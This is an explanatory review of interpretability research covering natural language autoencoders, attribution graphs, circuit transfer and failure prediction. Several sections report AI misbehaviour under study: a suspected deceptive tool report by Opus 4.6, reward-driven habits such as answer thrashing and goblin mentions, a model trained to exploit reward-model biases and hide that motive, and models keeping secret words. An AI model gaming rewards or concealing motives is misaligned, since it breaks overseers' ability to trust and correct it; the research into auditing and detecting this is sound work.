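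Early analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was deliberately misleading the user. An attribution graph suggested an unintentional cause. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active at that point. A feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's output. When the model wrote its reply, attention heads drew on both, and the earlier answer had more influence.

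The deception features became active after the model had written the wrong report, which fits this account. Matching NLA descriptions also appeared after the report, including "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy after writing the report and had not planned to deceive.

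The lack of earlier descriptions of deception is weak evidence by itself, because NLAs miss things. In a different test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a safety evaluation, but NLA descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention this. The attribution graph is better evidence because it identifies another source for the 491, though it only estimates influence. If the account is right, weakening the "ends in 91" feature should make the model report 492. The model should also report the tool's output more faithfully when a sum is too hard to work out while reading.

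The two published accounts differ on what each tool contributed. In the system card, the explanation comes from the graph, and the text descriptions support a later point about deception. In the NLA paper, the descriptions suggest that the model relied on a stored answer, and the graph serves as a check on that reading. In both accounts, the evidence that the two answers compete comes from the graph.

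### The problem with the answer 48

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes went back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the system card's example, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but keeps writing 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects itself, writes 48 again and eventually attributes the error to a demon. Its final reply derives 24 and then gives 48 as the answer.

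An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. At one token of the problem, the NLA's description included "the standard answer is 48". Both findings suggest that the model had memorised 48 as the answer, rather than made a mistake while working it out.

The model favored 48 because, according to the training records, it had earned more reward for that answer than for 24. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model when its answer matches a stored one, and the stored answer to this problem was wrong. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong stored answers.

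This could make a model alternate between answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the memorised answer adds 5 to the logit of "48" and the working adds 4 to the logit of "24". If these are the only likely tokens, the model writes "48" 73% of the time at temperature 1. If a sentence rejecting 48 then adds 2 to the logit of "24", the model writes "24" 73% of the time instead. As the influence of that sentence fades, "48" becomes the more likely answer again.

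Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they had already attributed the behaviour to memorised wrong answers before they examined it with NLAs, so the inspection confirmed a suspicion. A causal test would suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model settled on 24.

The transcript reads like distress, and a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. The same feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many long ones with no expressed distress, so its activity alone doesn't identify thrashing. Anthropic did not see this distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training. That fits the proposed cause, since to trigger it a user would have to pose a problem for which the model had learned a wrong answer.

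### Goblins

OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. By then, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that makes goblins far more common with Nerdy than without it:

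(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. If mentioning the creatures had no effect on the reward, that share should have been about half.

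Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that fantasy tasks earned higher rewards. It doesn't show that the words themselves raised the reward, because replies that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in the same reply and scoring it again.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the network uses in every conversation, so a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers fine-tune a model on some of its own outputs, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones, and these can then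 become training examples for the next model. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unexpected mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, which supports the idea that the habit had spread. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, this instruction appeared twice in the model's prompt.

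Goblin mentions fell after Nerdy was retired, but that setting produced two-thirds of them, so removing it would have reduced them whatever the original cause. Testing the cause would require training a model from the start without the reward or the creature-filled examples and checking whether it still mentions goblins unusually often.

OpenAI does not report looking at activations, which would probably have added little. Finding a goblin feature that was active in Nerdy conversations would not have given researchers much information beyond the word counts, and they would still have needed the training records to find the reward.

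### How often NLA descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions against the texts that the activations came from. It judged about 64% of claims about general themes to be correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about other details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

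The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes. The language-switching evidence consists of one such theme, which recurred throughout each of five transcripts. The descriptions of deception after "491", however, come from only a few tokens, and nobody can check their claim about the model's own processing against the text.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model compared each claim with the source text. Another saw only the NLA's description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates:

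| Model | Claims the text contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation picked from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions carry a lot of information even though most of their claims lack support. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified a passage about someone's real name, but it included three invented names, one of them "Kristopher Ellis".

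More training does not fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing faults. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, Flow-NLA, which rewards descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

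A mostly false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction, because the reconstruction score seems to reflect the general subject much more than particular facts. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the Qwen NLA, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a related check often missed a topic that was known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it.

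To test the head start, researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge rated only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims as plausible, and 0.7% of the other's. Even the false descriptions almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part of each description about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. A good score may therefore rest on one correct detail among many invented ones. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, though, and the Opus 4.6 NLA made far fewer implausible claims.

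Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no reconstruction score could establish that an explanation is true. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and as being the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the mention of "sorry" alone. Replacing the rest of the description with a false account of the activation's purpose would lower the score only if the new wording moved the reconstructed vector away from the original. Establishing what the activation does requires an intervention.

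Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened in two cases. In one, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model stopped ending its line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. In the other case, the instructions included a reward for even numbers, and the model gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model in the same way, it gave more odd numbers.

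These tests show that editing the text can produce a vector that changes behaviour in line with the edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the second test as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since steering would have the same effect in each case.

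### Could someone have guessed the causes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using an NLA only to suggest ideas that researchers then test in other ways, which makes its mistakes matter less. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), three of whose four members also worked on the NLA paper, question in *Would this change your answer?* whether researchers needed an NLA to come up with the ideas. They described the language switching, the misreported tool result, the answer thrashing and the rhyme planning to Claude Opus without giving the causes, and report that it could guess the cause in every case.

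The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have affected the details they included. Wrong explanations can also be plausible. When a model reports 491 after a tool returns 492, the correct guess is that it relied too heavily on its own arithmetic, but deliberate deception is also a reasonable guess and would produce the same reply. The developer would respond very differently to deception, since it is a much more serious problem. Inspection seems to have helped most here, because it provided evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

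Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help explain ordinary odd behaviour in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with one of these models and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 predicted no better with NLA descriptions, SAE features or answers from an activation oracle than with the conversation alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the detail being edited and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test did not include attribution graphs, the tool that helped most in explaining the 491.

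### Auditing without the training data

Anthropic traced the language switching and the thrashing to training data that an outside auditor would not have. To test whether NLAs could make up for the missing data, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's outputs during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

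The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions labelled this as a known reward-model bias.

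That is a clear improvement, although the auditors with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of their attempts. Several details in the paper also make the result look less general:

- The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for Opus 4.6, named specific biases but never the idea behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
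- The researchers adapted an existing grading scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they judged that it had undervalued such evidence. This is reasonable, but it helps auditors who have an NLA.
- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditors found. They helped to connect the behaviours to a single cause.
- When auditors could search the original text corpus that contained the invented documents, the search worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing.

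Comparing two versions of a model may make hidden training easier to detect. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA. The NLA's description revealed the word for most models.

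Karvonen and colleagues suggest that NLAs do well on such tests because a secret word or a hidden motive shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out in a description. They suggest that NLAs do poorly on everyday behaviour because, when an ordinary detail of the prompt causes the behaviour, a description that mentions the detail looks unremarkable. The three Claude cases are more like the secret words. "Russian" did not appear in the distressed person's message, and the model represented 491 and 48 before anyone had written either number.

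## Does an explanation found on some prompts hold on others?

Researchers develop explanations on a limited set of prompts. Anthropic checked its reading of the language switching on five transcripts, and Yang and colleagues used about six instruction wordings for each task. An explanation can predict failures only if it also holds on prompts that weren't used to find it. In practice, explanations often hold only partly on new prompts. Counting the components that prompts share is a poor way to find out how far an explanation holds, although one might expect a finding about a head on one prompt to apply to every prompt that uses that head.

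### One circuit, two mechanisms

To show that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two tasks that have little in common. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other, which researchers call entity binding, lists objects in boxes ("The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C") and asks what one of the boxes contains. They found a circuit for each task, and then a third from a dataset that was half additions and half boxes. Each circuit kept the top 5% of the network's connections. On new prompts, the circuits had these faithfulness scores:

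| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The boxes circuit and the addition circuit each fail on the other's task, so the network evidently does the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but it is mostly a combination of the other two circuits. It shares 55% of its connections with only the boxes circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A researcher who saw only its scores could mistake it for a single mechanism that the network uses for both tasks.

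If a model handles some prompts within a single task differently from others, researchers could mix the two kinds without noticing. They would be unlikely to make that mistake with two separate tasks, such as addition and boxes.

### From the first box to the eighth

To look for such cases, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the word order or the number of items. For two variants i and j of the same task, they calculated

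shortfall = f(C(j) on j) − f(C(i) on j)

where C(i) is the circuit found on variant i and f is its faithfulness. If the shortfall was larger than chance differences between test prompts could explain, they concluded that the circuit from i did not transfer to j.

Of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. Box prompts make up 101 of the 136 pairs, so these proportions mostly describe one task. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of names, both circuits transferred in all nine pairs.

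In one test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, starting with "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and ends with a question about one box. The circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Suppose the full model gives the right object a lead of 6 points, and gives no object a lead when its activations come from the contrasting prompt, which asks about a box that isn't on the list. The circuit alone would then give the right object a lead of 0.93 × 6 = 5.6 points for the first box, but only 0.27 × 6 = 1.6 points for the eighth. The other 4.4 points for the eighth box would depend on connections outside the circuit.

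Users would see no sign of this. The model is right 96% of the time about the first box and 99% of the time about the seventh, so late positions are not harder for it. The change inside the network also seems to be gradual. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

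Overlap was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring boxes and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Over all 136 pairs, however, overlap did not predict transfer well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

One-way transfer is easy to understand when one variant is harder. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but a circuit for two did not cover sums of three. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in how a model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Activations from other sentence templates controlled the verb in the simplest template, but not the reverse. The circuit otherwise transferred well to new subjects and verbs, and most changes to the main template left its score between 81% and 88%, compared with 83% for the original.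 The exception was adding an adverb just before the verb.

Rai and colleagues' remedy for mixed circuits is to group the prompts before looking for a circuit:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much each connection contributed to the answer.
2. Mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total.
3. Compress the marks to 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts whose numbers are similar.
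4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

Grouping the prompts worked fairly well for the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Nearly all prompts ended up in a group dominated by their own variant, and in four pairs the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed any such boundary in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently do better than random splits, even though the researchers had specified the number of groups. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which would be necessary to predict a failure on that prompt.

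### The same heads can receive different signals

The field's standard test case is a sentence such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", which should end with "Justin". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes such sentences using 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect which name has occurred twice, others reduce attention to it, and a third group copies the other name.

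*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this procedure should fail, such as those in which both names occur twice. The circuit still worked, using a mechanism missing from the original account. For the new prompts, the list of heads was therefore right but the explanation of what they do was wrong.

An attention head can also do the same job in response to different inputs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for every prompt, and they trace why each head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to attending from position d to position s is

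score = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s) = Σ σ(k) (x(d) · u(k)) (v(k) · x(s))

where x is the residual stream and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition that Miyashita applied to the output table. It splits the score into separate channels, one for each k. What an earlier component writes into one channel is a possible signal to the head. Franco and colleagues remove the most influential signals one by one until the head no longer attends to that word, then repeat the process for the components that sent them.

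They did this for many sentences about two people, varying the order of the names and 15 details of wording. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each name order, and the wording hardly mattered. The circuits of Pythia-160M, another small model, fell into more clusters, which corresponded to differences in wording. A detail that changes the computation in one model may therefore make little difference in another.

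In GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name whether it comes first or second, but the signals that direct the head are very different in the two cases. When the prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". If the right name comes first, that signal can't identify it, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Removing the second-item signal should therefore make the model fail when the right name comes second, but have little effect when it comes first.

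Translations gave a similar result. In the multilingual model mGPT, English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task used many of the same components. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, because some signals were specific to a language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Languages with more different grammars tended to have more different circuits (correlation 0.83), but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

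The descriptions of signals are less certain than the clusters. Language models wrote and judged the descriptions, and by Franco and colleagues' test, 63% of GPT-2's signals were interpretable, compared with 31% for the larger Gemma-2 2B. The researchers traced only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the clusters show that a model can succeed by several methods, but not whether it fails because it uses the wrong one for a prompt.

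*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that circuits for verb agreement in GPT-2 small cluster by template, and points out that this variety matters for steering. Adjusting a circuit found with one template may have little effect on the same task in another.

### Different mechanisms, or a noisy search?

Two circuits can also differ because the search for them is unreliable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of a connection e as a quantity that researchers estimate from a sample of prompts:

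μ(e) = average of S(e, x) over prompts x

Here S(e, x) is the effect of patching that connection on prompt x. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. A commonly used fast approximation varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than its mean. Circuit-finding methods rank the connections by their estimated effects and keep the top ones, so a small change in the estimates can alter whether many connections near the cutoff are kept.

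Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the same prompts and found a circuit for each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. When the team reworded the prompts instead, the average overlap was 0.80. This higher average may not mean that rewording changed the circuits less than resampling did, because it leaves out the verb-agreement prompts, which the team did not reword.

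The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. On the task of completing a range of years with a later year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections, yet each matched the full model's answers about 80% of the time. On the two-name task, circuits for the same model had between 3 and 12 connections, and their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Circuits that reproduce so little of the behaviour would be poor explanations even if every search found the same one, so their instability is weaker evidence about circuits with high faithfulness.

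Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. They note that unstable results don't prove that a task has no unique circuit, because better estimates might remove some of the noise.

Circuits that look different can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, such as answering "D" after "A B C D" and a later "A B C". They extracted 75 circuits using prompts that differed only in how common their tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits performed at least 99% as well as the full circuits.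 Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the circuit comparison detected the difference.

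In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits. They found a circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many that can carry out the task, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism.

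However, a circuit that can do the task alone may not be doing it in the full network. Deleting the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. The second circuit can apparently do the task when the rest of the network is disabled, but not when most of it is active.

These findings weaken any argument based on low overlap. They are less of a problem for Rai and colleagues, who tested whether each circuit could reproduce the behaviour on the other variant. Still, a failed transfer applies only to the circuit tested. Another circuit, equally faithful on questions about the first box, might also have worked on questions about the eighth.

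High overlap can mislead too, if every task uses the same components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, logic and science questions. They found a circuit for each prompt and checked how much of it belonged to the set of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's circuits:

| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurred (median) | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's |
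|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts, but ablating the addition circuit harms performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs, which probably perform computations that any task needs. Circuits of neurons are much more task-specific, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary test on one model, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

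### Four tests of a component's role

Researchers often want to say something more specific than that a head belongs to a circuit, for example that it tells the network to add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence for such a claim:

- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
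- **Same-prompt repair:** after the ablation, putting the original activation back restores the behaviour on the same prompt.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the first computation there.

Quirke applied these tests to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the most instructive case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is asked what time it is some hours after or before a given time, so it has to add or subtract.

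Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486, a factor of 1.6. The kind of task in the prompt could usually be decoded with a probe on such groups of heads. The most important of the five was head 0 in layer 0. Restoring its original activation on the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it on the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore passes the first three tests, so a researcher might well conclude that it carries the operation.

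To test for transfer, Quirke copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. For example, the first might ask for the time two hours after 3:00 and the second for the time two hours before. If the head encodes "add", this should shift the model's answer from 1:00 towards 5:00. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

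The control used an activation from a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt but differed in other ways. There was no new operation to transfer, yet the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, making that answer 3.8 times as likely. Subtracting this from the original rise of 1.209 leaves −0.129, so the original rise is not evidence that the head carried the operation. Wrong answers in the right format also became more likely. The activation seems to have carried general information about the prompt it came from.

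A first-layer head was unlikely to carry an operation, because it reads only the tokens' own vectors. It could pass on the word "after", but not anything that later layers compute from it. Heads in later layers did no better. Quirke lists eight heads and groups of heads that could repair their own prompts in this way, and none transferred a computation cleanly. For a head in layer 25 of the Mistral model, moving the activation changed the score by only 0.001.

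The evidence has gaps. Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, with 25 questions per type, and many of the results lack confidence intervals. Two positive controls, in which a transferable state was known to exist, also limit what the failures mean:

- Adding a function vector to Qwen raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, success stayed at 0%.
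- Quirke trained a tiny network three times to add and subtract. In one of the three, a compact internal state controlled the operation, and adding the corresponding direction switched it 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two networks did not form such a state.

The failed transfers were attempts to override an explicit instruction using an attention head in a full-sized model, and neither control did this. So Quirke claims only that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish a transferable state, not that models lack one.

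### Task heads that did transfer

Lexical task heads, whose outputs name the task, did better. When Yang and colleagues patched these heads' average outputs into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't state a task, the patch supplied the missing task. The effect was similar whether the averages came from instructions or from examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on the capitals task, even though related tasks share many of these heads. The effect therefore depended on what the heads output, not just on whether they were active. This answers part of Li and Subramani's worry about components that serve every task, since a head shared by several tasks can produce a different output for each.

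But "Japan:" doesn't specify a task, and that was also the condition in which Quirke's function vector worked. The Python steering was a harder test because the heads had to override a prompt that asked for JavaScript. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector could likewise override a request for a synonym, so steering can override a stated request for at least some tasks and models.

Several differences might explain why patching Quirke's heads did not have this effect. Yang and colleagues patched in the outputs of many heads together, averaged over many prompts and scaled up. Quirke patched in the outputs of one to five heads at normal strength, from one prompt at a time. The two teams also chose their heads differently. One used ablation, which finds heads that a task needs for any reason, and the other used the logit lens, which finds heads whose outputs decode to words that name the task.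 To find out which difference matters, a researcher could patch the "opposite" heads' outputs into prompts that ask for synonyms, first at normal strength and then amplified, using outputs from other synonym prompts as the control.

### Does shared machinery predict which prompts work?

The claim that sharing makes behaviour predictable can also be tested directly, by checking whether a model succeeds more often on prompts that use the same machinery. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), 13 models solved sums written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words. For each format, the researchers picked out the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answers, right or wrong. They then compared these neurons with the ones for digits:

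| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their circuit for digits also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75), and the same was true in Spanish (0.58). In Italian, the correlation was not statistically significant. These comparisons don't show that low overlap causes the errors. The models got most Italian problems wrong, so the Italian circuit is largely one that produces wrong answers, and we wouldn't expect it to closely match a circuit that produces right ones.

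Comparing individual problems in the same format is more informative. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of all the neurons in the circuit for digits. The model was almost always wrong when this total was low, and more likely to be right when it was high, though it still often failed. Because the total includes the whole set of neurons, it can predict success even if different neurons matter for different problems, as Li and Subramani's results suggest. But for Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as the total did in English, and much better in Spanish and Italian.

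These results allow limited predictions about new prompts, with more confidence about failure than about success. Suppose the "opposite" heads are active on ten wordings of the antonym question that the model answers correctly. If an eleventh wording leaves them nearly inactive, a researcher has some reason to expect wrong answers. If it activates them, the model may still fail, because later heads may respond differently or depend on other signals that the new wording doesn't produce. The researcher could check by patching the heads' outputs from the eleventh wording into a bare prompt and comparing the result with what happens when she patches in their outputs from the ten successful wordings and from a different task.

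## Can internal evidence predict a failure, or repair it?

A developer who knows which activations tend to accompany errors could build a tool that reads them on every prompt and warns of likely failures. The tool would be worth having only if it predicted failures better than signals that are easier to obtain, such as the probabilities the model gives to its own answers. The developer might also hope to learn from the activations what to change to get the right answer.

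### Separating old failures or forecasting new ones

Researchers usually take answers already marked right or wrong, compare the activations behind them, and look for a feature, or train a probe, that separates the two groups. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, they will often find one that does. To predict failures, the feature or probe has to work on prompts that weren't used to find or train it, and ideally on prompts of a different kind, such as questions with typos when the earlier ones had none.

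A forecast also has to come before the error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses attribution graphs to judge the steps in a model's reasoning, and compares graphs computed at the end of a step with graphs computed just before it begins. Only the earlier graphs could be used to predict an error in that step.

The usual measure of a failure detector is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Even a detector with a good AUC can raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 30 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about six in seven warnings are false.

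### GPT-2 and the word "keys"

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that accompany GPT-2 small's failures on the two-name task. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Tom". They generated 300 prompts from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence templates, and the model got 239 right. They used an SAE to split the residual stream entering layer 8 into 24,576 features.

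One feature was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its automatic label was "cryptographic keys", and it was active almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys (93.3%), but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that ordinary keys were activating a representation of encryption keys, which then disrupted the choice of name, and they tested this with three controls.

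In the first test, ablating the feature at every position in the 45 prompts lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. Removing this feature was not enough to repair the answers, though several features together, or something in an earlier layer, might still be responsible for the failures.

Second, they checked whether the SAE helped predict failures. A classifier had an AUC of 0.839 using only the "keys" feature, 0.927 using the 100 features that best separated failures from successes, and 0.929 using the 768 raw numbers of the residual stream. The SAE therefore made the signal easier to label but did not improve prediction. A rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys" would also have an AUC of about 0.84 on these prompts, so the "keys" feature alone was no more predictive than reading the prompt.

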